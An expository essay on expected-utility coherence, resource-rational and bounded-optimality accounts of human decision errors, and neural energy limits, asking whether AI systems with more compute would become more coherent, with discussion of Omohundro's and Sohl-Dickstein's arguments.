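# Resource-rational accounts of human incoherence, and whether more compute would remove it

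## What coherence is, and the argument from human limits to coherent AI

Coherence, in decision theory, is a property of a set of choices and beliefs. Choices are coherent when a single agent could have made all of them using one fixed scale for how good each outcome is and one consistent view of how likely it is. Expected-utility theory makes this idea precise, and since the 1950s economists and psychologists have documented many cases in which people depart from it. In one case, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, 72 per cent of respondents chose the certain rescue, but 78 per cent chose the gamble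 when the same programmes were described by how many people would die.

Many researchers attribute such contradictions to the limits of the mind. People have little time, memory and energy for any one decision, so they use shortcuts, which sometimes give conflicting answers. If this explanation is right, an AI system with far more computation available should contradict itself far less.

### Expected utility and its axioms

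A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome:

EU = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

Utilities are defined by preferences between gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but the person's preferences determine the relative distances between the utilities.

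In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function of this kind exists exactly when an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. (An agent who ranks options in a circle is open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off for certain.)

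*Continuity* means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome can then be so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain. Many people balk at this when the outcome is death and the gain is $10, though they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. *Independence* means that if B is at least as good as A, a lottery that yields B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields A with that probability and C otherwise. The choice between two lotteries should therefore not depend on what they have in common.

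Philosophers give up completeness more readily than any other axiom. A reasonable person may not need to have a view on whether two more literate people are better or worse than two more people who live to sixty. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other axioms.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, like the printed odds of a lottery. A mountaineer who wonders whether the weather will hold has no such odds and must supply her own. For cases like hers, Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among actions satisfy a somewhat longer list of axioms, they determine a utility function and a single set of probabilities that represents the agent's beliefs. A coherent agent's beliefs therefore obey the probability calculus. No probability falls below zero, a certain event has probability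 one, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. So "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone.

Expected-utility coherence combines the two requirements. An agent is coherent in this sense if its choices could all come from maximising the expectation of one fixed utility function under one consistent set of probabilities. Incoherence is any departure from that.

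### The Allais choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation of independence. His example uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets and two separate choices.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| First choice, option B | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| Second choice, option C | $1M | $1M | nothing |
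| Second choice, option D | nothing | $5M | nothing |

Option A is a certain $1M. Option B is an 89 per cent chance of $1M, a 10 per cent chance of $5M and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Option C is an 11 per cent chance of $1M, and option D is a 10 per cent chance of $5M. Many people choose A over B and D over C.

Either choice is fine on its own. Someone who takes the sure million gives up $390,000 in average winnings, but utility need not rise in step with money. The trouble lies in the pair. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Choosing A over B then means

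u($1M) > 0.89·u($1M) + 0.10·u($5M), and so u($5M) < 1.1·u($1M).

Choosing D over C means

0.10·u($5M) > 0.11·u($1M), and so u($5M) > 1.1·u($1M).

Five million dollars would have to be worth both less than and more than 1.1 times as much as one million, which no utility function allows, however cautious or greedy the person. The table shows why. A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and C and D differ on those tickets in exactly the same way. The options within each pair agree in the last column, so that column should not affect the choice between them.

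People who choose this way often have a reason. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million would be bitter, while in the second choice they would probably have left with nothing anyway. The philosopher John Broome replies that the bitterness should count as part of the outcome. "Nothing, after refusing a sure million" is then a worse prize than plain "nothing", so the two choices no longer share a structure and the contradiction disappears. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, anyone can use this reply to explain away any violation. If every odd choice gets a new description of its outcome, the theory no longer counts any behaviour as incoherent. Calling an agent incoherent therefore always depends on first deciding which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about.

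The arithmetic in this example takes a minute. A person who follows it and still wants both A and D is not short of computation, and more computing power would not obviously change their mind.

### Broken axioms, changing answers and wrong answers

In ordinary speech, "incoherent" covers at least three faults. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of rain tomorrow. If she puts rain at 70 per cent and no rain at 50 per cent, the two add up to 120 per cent, which violates the axioms of probability. If she says 40 per cent now and 60 per cent five minutes later, having learned nothing in between, her answers show variance. And if she works in a desert and says 90 per cent rain and 10 per cent no rain every day, she has a systematic bias, because her forecasts are wrong in the same direction each time.

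The desert forecaster is perfectly coherent. Her numbers add up and she can bet on them consistently, but she will steadily lose money. Accuracy and coherence are separate standards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality adds that meeting one may get in the way of meeting the other. It gives a bread recipe with equal parts of salt and flour as an example of something coherent but foolish.

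It is less clear whether variance counts as incoherence, because the axioms govern preferences at one moment and people may change their minds. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that much of the experimental evidence for intransitive preferences shows people choosing differently at different times, which doesn't prove that they held a circular ranking at any one time. Still, if an agent strictly prefers tea at noon and coffee a minute later, with no new information and no change in its circumstances, no fixed utility function yields both answers. Taken together, the answers depart from expected-utility coherence, even if the agent's preferences were coherent at each moment. Random choices between options are consistent with coherence if the agent is truly indifferent between them.

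Reducing one of these faults may not reduce the others. Averaging many noisy answers reduces variance but not systematic bias. An agent could also learn to make its probabilities add up without making any of them more accurate.

### Simon and the limits of the chooser

The idea of judging choices against the chooser's limits comes from Herbert Simon. In the 1950s he set out to replace the all-knowing "economic man" of textbooks with a chooser that has only the information and computing capacity of real organisms, a programme he called bounded rationality. His favourite example was chess, where a player relying on exact calculation would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed that people instead *satisfice* "because they have not the wits to maximize". They set an aspiration level, look at options one after another, and take the first that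 reaches it.

A satisficer's choices depend on the order in which options turn up. Suppose a tenant takes the first flat she rates at 7 out of 10 or better. If an 8 comes up before a 9, she takes the 8; if the 9 comes up first, she takes the 9. An observer who saw both choices and assumed she had looked at every flat would think her preferences had reversed. If viewings became free and instant, she could see every flat and pick the best, and the apparent reversal would disappear. But if she keeps satisficing with the same aspiration level, she will stop at the same flat as before and just reach it sooner.

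### From limited humans to coherent machines

The argument under test has three steps.

1. Humans are incoherent because their cognitive resources are limited.
2. AI systems will be less limited.
3. So the incoherence of AI systems will shrink.

The most influential version of this reasoning comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that as systems acquire more resources, they will improve themselves "to become more and more rational". He added a motive to the three basic steps. Irrationality wastes resources by the agent's own standards, so an agent able to rewrite itself has a reason to remove it. He did not base his case on a diagnosis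 of human error. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) describes a similar motive for human engineers, using the example of a missile-defence system whose designer wants consistent decisions because lives depend on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has also relied on similar reasoning.

The claim about humans is the easiest to overstate. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, two psychologists who did much to develop the resource-based account, hold only that cognitive limits appear to play a role in "at least some" of the known biases. They attribute others to a mismatch between the laboratory task and the world people's strategies suit, or between what the experimenter meant and what the participants were trying to do. Wording alone can make a large difference. In the "Linda" problem, people read a description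 of a woman and often judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which breaks the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. When Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 which was more *frequent* instead of more probable, the share who made the error fell from 77 to 27 per cent, although the participants had no more brainpower.

Some biases don't fit neatly into one category, though. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after three heads a fair coin is due to land tails. Lieder and Griffiths count it among the biases that come from the environment, citing work by Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren. In any four flips, heads-heads-heads-tails and four heads are equally likely. But someone who watches a coin until one of these patterns appears waits 16 flips on average for the first and 30 for four heads, because runs of heads come in clumps. Over a short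 stretch of more than four flips, people are therefore more likely to see the pattern that ends in tails. This difference exists in the environment, but it misleads people partly because they experience and remember only short stretches, which is a limit of memory.

A machine that is less limited than a person is still limited. Omohundro wrote in the slides for his talk *Minds making minds* (2011) that "Full rationality is too expensive", with the consequence that real systems must often be irrational, though not arbitrarily so. Savage had already noticed the same difficulty in his own theory. To comply fully with it, a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. A faster machine can compute more digits, but some will always require more computation than it can perform.

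An AI system with enough compute to become more coherent may have better uses for it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, where he presented his paper, Omohundro (2009) expects an AI to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". His later essay makes this condition more precise with the rule that an efficient system divides its resources so that the last unit adds equally to expected utility wherever it is used. By that rule, a chess program with circular preferences among colours of paint would leave them unrepaired as long as an extra second of search won it more games. An agent has reason to repair only the inconsistencies that set back its own goals, and the size of its compute budget does not determine which ones those are.

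Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, and the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein have both doubted that capable systems must be coherent. Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that the more intelligent an agent is, the *less* coherent its behaviour tends to be, and supported this with a small survey of colleagues' judgements. He began with humans, who seem to be the cleverest animals but are also inconsistent and self-undermining. He argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and that a constraint should become harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex. He acknowledged that well-motivated actions would look incoherent to observers who failed to understand them, so clever agents may be judged less coherent than they are.

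The complexity argument holds if nothing inside the system works to keep its parts consistent with one another. Omohundro supposes that something does, and Sohl-Dickstein allows for this too, suggesting that sufficiently intelligent entities may examine their own behaviour and use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent. The two positions are compatible if coherence falls and then rises as ability increases. In that case, a prediction about the most capable systems would be a poor guide to systems of intermediate ability.

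## Resource-rational analysis: the best procedure a limited mind can run

Simon's tenant, who takes the first flat she rates at 7 out of 10 or better, could have picked a different standard. If she sets it too low, she ends up in a poor flat, and if she sets it too high, she spends months on viewings. Resource-rational analysis treats the choice of standard as a problem with a right answer. The best way to decide is the one with the best expected result after counting the time and effort spent deciding against it.

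### From medical software to models of the mind

The approach began with computer programs for doctors. Such a program can store medical knowledge as a network of probabilities linking diseases to symptoms. Calculating the exact probability of each disease can take longer than a patient can wait. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a 1987 paper that later went online, divided the value of a computation into the benefit of knowing more about the patient and the drawbacks of the computing itself, which include the harm from delay and the doctor's difficulty in following the program's reasoning.

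Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 100 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each minute of delay costs one point. A full analysis takes 20 minutes and is right 95 per cent of the time, so its net value is 95 − 20 = 75. A rule of thumb takes one minute and is right 85 per cent of the time, for a net value of 84. The rule of thumb wins, even though it is less accurate. On a computer ten times as fast, the full analysis is worth 93 and the rule of thumb 84.9, and the order reverses. Horvitz wrote that limits of this kind "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". (A heuristic is a cheap procedure that ignores part of the available information.)

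In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a formal standard called bounded optimality. As Lieder and Griffiths summarize it, a program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Expected-utility theory defines the best action, whereas bounded optimality defines the best program, taking into account everything that happens while it runs. A slow program misses chances because the world keeps changing while it computes. A real machine can always meet this standard, because its program is compared only with others that the same machine could run.

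### The formula and the steps of an analysis

Lieder and Griffiths apply the standard to people. For a single decision, the resource-rational procedure h* is

h* = the h in H that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

Here H is the set of procedures that this brain can run, u is the person's utility function and E is the expected value. The cost depends on how long the procedure takes, how much mental capacity it uses and what else the person could have done with that capacity. If a brain can count and remember but cannot apply the rules of probability exactly, H contains no exact probabilistic procedures, even if they would be useful.

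The expectation also depends on what the person knows, so a fuller version of the formula averages over all the environments that fit the person's information. Someone with misleading experience may therefore use the best procedure for the wrong environment, and faster thinking would not correct this.

Lieder and colleagues' (2017) study of gambling choices illustrates the five steps of a resource-rational analysis. Participants chose between bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew the probability of each colour but had to click on a payoff to see it.

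1. State the problem and its ideal solution. Here, it is to pick the bet with the highest expected payoff.
2. Assume a set of basic mental operations and a cost for each, such as the effort of uncovering and considering one payoff.
3. Find the procedure that best balances accuracy against cost. In this study, a computer program searched for it automatically.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
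5. Where the predictions fail, revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind and start again. Stop once the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still deviate.

For low-stakes choices in which one colour was much more likely than the rest, the program found a procedure that nobody had described before. A person using it checks only the payoffs for the most likely colour, one bet at a time, and takes the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use it for exactly this type of decision. As with the tenant's flats, the order of the bets can change the choice.

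### When to stop thinking

Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason, including when to stop and act. The basic rule is to keep thinking only while the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and effort of thinking more.

For the tenant, the rule yields an exact standard. Suppose that the ratings of flats are spread evenly between 0 and 10, new flats keep coming onto the market, and each viewing costs her the equivalent of 0.45 rating points. If the best flat so far has a rating of a, the next one beats it with probability (10 − a)/10, and by (10 − a)/2 points on average when it does. The expected gain from one more viewing is therefore

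(10 − a)²/20

At a = 7 this comes to 0.45, which equals the cost of a viewing, so 7 is the right standard. If the cost falls to 0.05, she should hold out for a 9, and if it falls to 0.0005, for a 9.9. She should insist on a 10 only if the cost is zero. A higher standard also makes her choice depend less on luck. With a standard of 7, the order of viewings can leave her with a flat up to three points worse than one she would have seen later, but with a standard of 9 the gap is at most one point.

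This problem is easy because every viewing is like the last. Usually the value of one thought depends on which thoughts come after it. Suppose a traveller wonders whether to buy a camera abroad. Neither the foreign price nor the exchange rate is useful to her without the other. If each takes one point of effort to look up and knowing both is worth five points, she should look up both. But if she follows a rule of weighing only the next step, she will see no benefit in looking up either and will stop at once.

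She could avoid this mistake by planning several steps ahead, but the number of plans grows quickly. With 20 possible mental operations, there are about 1.9 million ways to carry out five of them in sequence, even before considering what each might reveal. Comparing them all could easily take more effort than the decision is worth. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed in 2005 that people simplify by looking only one step ahead. In a simple experiment the following year, Gabaix and colleagues found that this shortcut correctly predicted how people searched for information, including where their search was worse than optimal. Lieder and Griffiths accept that even a resource-rational person will sometimes act too hastily and sometimes overthink.

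### Choice as a departure from habit

Another version of the theory leaves the procedure out and describes only how often an agent picks each option. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun set it out in 2013, borrowing from statistical physics and information theory. The agent starts with prior probabilities p₀, which describe what it would choose without any deliberation. Deliberation moves the probabilities towards better options, but each departure from the prior has a cost. The agent behaves as if it maximised

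expected utility − (1/β) × (distance of p from p₀)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The solution is

p(a) ∝ p₀(a)·exp(βU(a))

so the probability of choosing option a is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by an exponential of its utility. The number β stands for the resources available for the decision. At β = 0 the agent follows its prior, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably.

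If two options have utilities 1 and 0, the prior is even and β = 1, the weights are e ≈ 2.718 and 1, so the agent picks the better option 2.718/3.718 ≈ 73 per cent of the time. The table also covers an agent whose prior favours the worse option nine to one.

| β | Picks better option (even prior) | Two answers differ (even prior) | Picks better option (prior 9 to 1 against it) |
|---|---|---|---|
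| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.3% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.01% | 99.96% |

A larger β reduces both variance and the systematic bias that comes from a bad prior. But the agent never chooses an option whose prior probability is zero, however large β is. Choices between options of similar utility improve more slowly, because β multiplies the difference in utility. With utilities of 1 and 0.9, an agent at β = 5 picks the better option only 62 per cent of the time.

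In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the model on 30 people who solved puzzles online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles in a ring around three central circles. Participants had to colour the central circles so that every patch matched the centre in at least one position. Only one of the eight possible colourings worked. The display was a disguised logic problem, so people had to do some computing to find the answer. They practised four puzzles in trials of ten seconds, then did 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They did not know in advance how long a trial would be, so they could not plan how to use the time.

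For each person, Ortega and Stocker estimated a prior, a utility for each colouring of each puzzle, and a β for each duration. β rose roughly with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount. With less time, people fell back on their priors, which leaned towards the most frequent solution and towards all-black or all-white patterns. The fitted model differed from people's choice frequencies by 0.035 bits on average, where zero would be a perfect match. Without the prior, the error rose to 0.050 bits. A close fit is not surprising, because the model had many adjustable parameters. The steady rise in β is better evidence, since the researchers set the time limits and nothing in the fitting forced β to increase with them.

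For most participants, the model predicts perfect choices if time were unlimited. This extrapolates far beyond five seconds and assumes that each person's utilities would stay the same. A fifth puzzle, which appeared only in the test trials, shows the problem with that assumption. It was the most common practice puzzle with its colours reversed. Participants had not learned its answer, and their estimated utilities for the eight colourings were fairly similar, so a larger β makes little difference. Given a minute, a person could try all eight colourings and find the one that works, but the model cannot describe this because it holds utilities fixed.

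### What should happen as resources grow

In the procedure formula, more computing power lowers the cost of each procedure and adds new ones to H. Neither change can reduce the net value of the best procedure, because H still contains all the old ones.

But a faster computer can raise net value while making diagnoses less coherent. Suppose each minute of delay subtracts one point for some of the hospital's patients and ten for others. On the slow computer, the rule of thumb is best for everyone. On the fast one, the full analysis is best for patients who can wait (93 against 84.9), while the rule of thumb is still best for urgent cases (84 against 75). Two patients with the same symptoms can now get different diagnoses, which could not happen when the computer used one rule for everybody.

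The formula guarantees full coherence only when thinking carries no penalty and the machine can run the exact calculation. With any penalty, a resource-rational agent will leave some contradictions unrepaired, as the chess program does with its circular preferences among paint colours. Halving the penalty makes more repairs worthwhile, but not all of them. In the beta model, too, an agent with a finite β will sometimes pick the worse of two options, unless its prior rules that option out.

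People with limited computing power can still be coherent on a small scale. For example, they can rank three flats consistently. But if thinking takes any time or effort, the theory does not predict coherence across everything an agent might believe or choose.

### Constraints that fit any bias

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 25 commentaries alongside the paper by Lieder and Griffiths. Several commentators worried that a researcher can always find some limit that makes an odd behaviour look optimal. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed out that the theory is empty in the extreme case, because the way a brain is built constrains whatever it does. Christopher Bates and colleagues noted that researchers assume limited time when modelling decisions, limited storage when modelling memory, and speakers who save effort when modelling language. They warned that without a rule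 about what counts as a constraint, such explanations may be "just-so" stories. They preferred to use a single limit, on how much information a system can carry, in every domain.

Dobromir Rahnev gave the example that people tend to underuse probabilities an experimenter states outright. They may decide optimally but represent the probabilities in a distorted way, or they may represent them more accurately and decide badly. A researcher who can freely adjust the assumed distortion can make the behaviour look optimal in either case. Rahnev therefore wanted models with every number fixed in advance, and noted that very few published models meet this standard.

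People often misjudge the probability that two events will both happen. Adam Sanborn and colleagues, who are sympathetic to resource-rational analysis, described three rival explanations. People may average the separate probabilities, which is robust when the inputs are noisy. They may represent events in a way that follows the mathematics of quantum theory, which saves representational resources. Or they may imagine only a few random examples, which saves time. All three explanations have a resource-rational justification, and they probably can't all be true. They also differ on what extra resources would do. More time should help someone who has imagined too few examples, but there is no obvious reason it would help someone who averages to guard against noise.

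Lieder and Griffiths reply that mental limits are real properties of the brain, which researchers can measure separately, for example with tests of memory capacity or processing speed. Where no such measurement exists, they say, a model should predict findings it was not built to explain. They concede that their models are hard to refute in practice because these limits are hard to measure.

The gambling study comes closer to their standard than most, because the program produced the new procedure before the follow-up experiment tested whether people used it. In the puzzle experiment, the researchers controlled the time limit directly. But both studies concern short laboratory tasks. Their success gives little reason to expect that relaxing an unmeasured mental limit would remove an everyday bias attributed to it.

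### Whether anything found the optimum

Evolution and learning might also have settled on procedures that are merely adequate. Davis and Marcus observed that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and that pilots use checklists because nobody can trust memory when lives are at stake. They also noted that ordinary people can greatly improve their recall with the method of loci, imagining items along a familiar route. The brain's hardware therefore cannot fully explain how little people usually remember.

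Lieder and Griffiths answer that memory may have adapted to problems that mattered during human evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, even if that made it worse at remembering ten-digit numbers. They also say that a procedure should be judged by its average performance, so occasional failures do not refute the theory. The point about averages is fair, but it means a critic would need to know every situation for which the procedure evolved. Rahnev objected that nobody could describe all the environments a person and their ancestors had experienced.

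Where researchers can calculate the optimum, people come fairly close without reaching it. In planning tasks that Lieder and Griffiths review, participants achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but their individual steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way a set of dots is moving, people gather more evidence than would maximise their rewards.

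Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raised a harder case, in which beliefs move in the opposite direction from the evidence. In a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fabricated news report saying that newly discovered letters proved otherwise. Those who accepted the report then believed more strongly in Jesus's divinity. A shortage of time or memory could explain why someone adjusts a belief too little, but it is harder to see how it would reverse the direction. Lieder and Griffiths point to existing rational models of how evidence can make people's beliefs diverge. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already argued that such models rely on people distrusting the source, which does not apply to readers who accepted the report.

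Kimele Persaud and colleagues, who study children, raised the possibility that an error caused by limited resources could persist after those resources grow. A child with a small working memory may learn to search for solutions only near the first one that comes to mind. Her memory later improves, but by then the narrow search has become a habit, and it is unclear what would prompt her to look for a better method.

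In their response, Lieder and Griffiths say that resource rationality is a method for finding good models of the mind and that people "may be far from rational in certain situations". This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the argument from human limits to coherent AI works only if limited resources actually cause human incoherence.

### Optimising the optimiser

Choosing the best procedure takes computation too. If a person must first work out how to decide, she might also have to work out how to work that out, and so on without end. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never solve the formula themselves. Most of the search for good procedures has already happened through evolution, childhood development and learning, so a person can usually apply a simple rule straight away. When she has several rules, she may use another rough rule to pick one.

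Searching for a better procedure is worthwhile when the same kind of decision comes up often. Suppose the search takes 1,000 points of effort and each use of the new procedure saves a tenth of a point. The search would waste effort if the decision came up only once, but it breaks even after 10,000 uses. Programmers can make the same calculation, and Horvitz already distinguished between analysing a program's methods when designing it and analysing them while it runs.

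The reply stops the regress by relying on evolution and learning to find good procedures, an assumption that Davis and Marcus question. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford added that learners have only finite experience of their environment, which may limit how efficient their procedures become even after very long learning. A changing environment makes this worse. If conditions shift after 5,000 decisions and the new procedure no longer helps, it has saved only half the effort it took to find.

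## Energy costs, noisy signals and context-dependent choice

In a living brain, part of the cost in the resource-rational formula is energy. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's background activity. When energy is short, nerve cells may send noisier signals, and noisy signals may lead a person to value the same thing differently from one moment to the next. The evidence that scarcity makes signals noisier comes from animals, while the evidence that noisy signals lead to inconsistent choices comes mostly from people choosing between gambles.

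### The price of a signal

Nerve cells communicate through spikes, brief electrical pulses that run along a cell's output fibre. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another cell, it releases a chemical that lets a small current into the receiving cell. Sodium enters the cells at both stages, and they have to pump it back out, using one molecule of ATP, their fuel, for every three ions.

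In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used such figures to draw up an energy budget for the rat's cortex. They assigned 47 per cent to spikes and 34 per cent to the currents in receiving cells, according to the review *Synapses*. In 2003 Peter Lennie also estimated that spikes used more energy. Later work reversed this ranking. Attwell and Laughlin had relied on measurements from squid, whose giant nerve fibres use energy less efficiently than those of mammals. Both budgets also probably assumed too low a chance that a spike triggers the release of neurotransmitter, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports a revised split of about 20 per cent for spikes and about 50 per cent for their effects on receiving cells.

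Estimates of the energy used by one spike differ threefold, from 119 million ATP molecules in that paper to 384 million in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*. A rodent's nerve cell uses about 2.2 billion ATP molecules per second in total. If it spent all of this on spikes, it could fire about 19 times a second by the lower estimate and six times by the higher one. Actual average rates are between 1.5 and 4 spikes a second. A cell therefore doesn't have enough energy to mark every small difference in brightness or value with many extra spikes.

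More energy would not automatically produce better signals, because cells also need energy to maintain themselves. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, estimated that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly to information processing. In slices of young rat brain, they found that cells use a lot of energy to rebuild their internal scaffolding and make fats.

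### Underfed mice and blurred vision

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, tested the link between energy and precision directly. They restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 85 per cent of normal, and compared them with mice that ate freely. All the mice could eat their fill just before the recordings, so short-term hunger does not explain the differences between the groups.

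In the underfed mice, the incoming currents in the visual cortex fell by 29 per cent, and so did the energy needed to reverse them. The cells still fired as often as before because their resting voltage had moved closer to the firing threshold and each unit of current changed that voltage more. But this also amplified random fluctuations. Cells that normally respond to lines near one angle responded to a range of angles 32 per cent wider.

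Underfeeding impaired only fine visual distinctions. A program that decoded the cells' activity distinguished an outdoor scene from a view of the home cage equally well in both groups, but it was worse at distinguishing two scenes from the same place in the underfed mice. The researchers also trained mice to swim towards one pattern of stripes to find a platform. Underfed mice did as well as the others when the wrong pattern differed by 10 degrees, but worse when it differed by 7.5.

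Precision returned once the mice had eaten freely for several days and regained their weight. It also returned after ten days of treatment with leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases in proportion to its mass, while the mice were still on the restricted diet. This suggests that their brains could have sustained more precise signals, at least for a while, but were saving energy in response to low leptin. Supplying more of a resource may do little if the system that rations it does not respond.

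A follow-up study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024), found much weaker effects in females. Energy use in the visual cortex fell by 24 per cent in underfed males and 12 per cent in underfed females, while selectivity for angles fell by 27 per cent in males and 13 per cent in females. The female declines were not statistically significant, although the researchers could not rule out a small effect. Leptin fell by 72 per cent in the males and 28 per cent in the females.

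Neither study tested whether underfed mice choose inconsistently between goods. Less precise signals should make an animal's responses to hard comparisons more variable, but we would need other evidence to conclude that its preferences are inconsistent.

### Why hard thinking feels costly

Hard thinking seems to use too little extra energy for energy to be its main cost. *The restless brain* reports that tasks often raise the brain's energy use by less than 5 per cent, and *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little* cites an estimate that an effortful task adds at most 0.2 calories. However, *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* (2024) points to animal studies in which mental tasks depleted glucose in particular brain regions, even when blood sugar stayed level. Both findings can be right, since a sharp rise in energy use in one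 small region barely changes the brain's total. Still, a person who gives up after ten minutes of mental arithmetic has probably not run out of energy.

In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues instead proposed that demanding work leaves behind by-products such as glutamate, a chemical that cells release at synapses. If they are right, rest should help because it gives the brain time to clear these by-products, but extra fuel should not help.

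Robert Kurzban and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the cost of mental effort is an opportunity cost. On their account, as summarised in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, concentrating on one task uses limited mental resources that could be used for something else, and fatigue is a signal to switch to a more worthwhile task.

If they are right, thinking faster may not make people more careful. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check a set of decisions for contradictions, and could earn one point a minute by doing something else. She gives up ten points to do the check. If she becomes twice as fast at everything, the check takes five minutes, but she could now earn two points a minute elsewhere. She still gives up ten points, so she will skip the check whenever she would have skipped it before. She gives up less only if her checking speeds up more than her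 other work, or if she starts to run out of other things worth doing.

Fatigue can also make choices less consistent. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) gave one group 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work while another watched relaxing videos. They reported that fatigue destabilised both what people preferred and how they chose. This fits all three accounts of effort, so it does not show which resource people would need more of to choose consistently.

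### Efficient coding and the company an option keeps

A nerve cell has a limited number of distinguishable levels of activity. According to the theory of efficient coding, the brain devotes most of them to the values it encounters most often. Suppose a cell has ten levels. If they cover prices from £0 to £1,000, each level spans £100, so £40 and £60 produce the same signal. If the cell adapts to prices from £0 to £100, each level spans £10, and the two prices produce different signals. But adapting also moves the signal for £60 from near the bottom of the cell's range to above the middle.

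People come close to the best possible accuracy in perceptual tasks, but their economic preferences often reverse when the context changes. *Do humans make good decisions?* (Summerfield and Tsetsos, 2015) discusses efficient coding as an explanation for this contrast.

More levels would solve part of this problem. With a thousand, the cell could tell £40 from £60 in either setting. But if a shopper remembers one item only as "near the top" of a cheap range and a better one only as "near the bottom" of an expensive range, she may still prefer the worse one. However fine the scale, she needs to remember which range each signal came from to avoid this mistake.

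Another proposed form of efficient coding is divisive normalisation, in which the signal for an option depends on everything else on offer:

signal = V / (s + sum of all the values on offer)

Here V is the option's own value and s is a constant. If s = 1 and two snacks are worth 10 and 9, their signals are 10/20 = 0.50 and 9/20 = 0.45. Adding a third snack worth 5 lowers these signals to 0.40 and 0.36. The gap between the best two shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, so the same amount of noise will more often lead someone to pick the second-best. But the order of the signals never changes, because all the options have the same denominator. Without noise the person would always take the best snack, so greater precision would remove this effect completely.

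Researchers dispute whether the effect that normalisation predicts on people's choices replicates, so how much human inconsistency it explains is uncertain. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* traces inconsistent choices in a roundworm to normalisation in the pathways that sense chemicals. This shows that the mechanism operates in a much simpler nervous system, but it doesn't settle the dispute about people.

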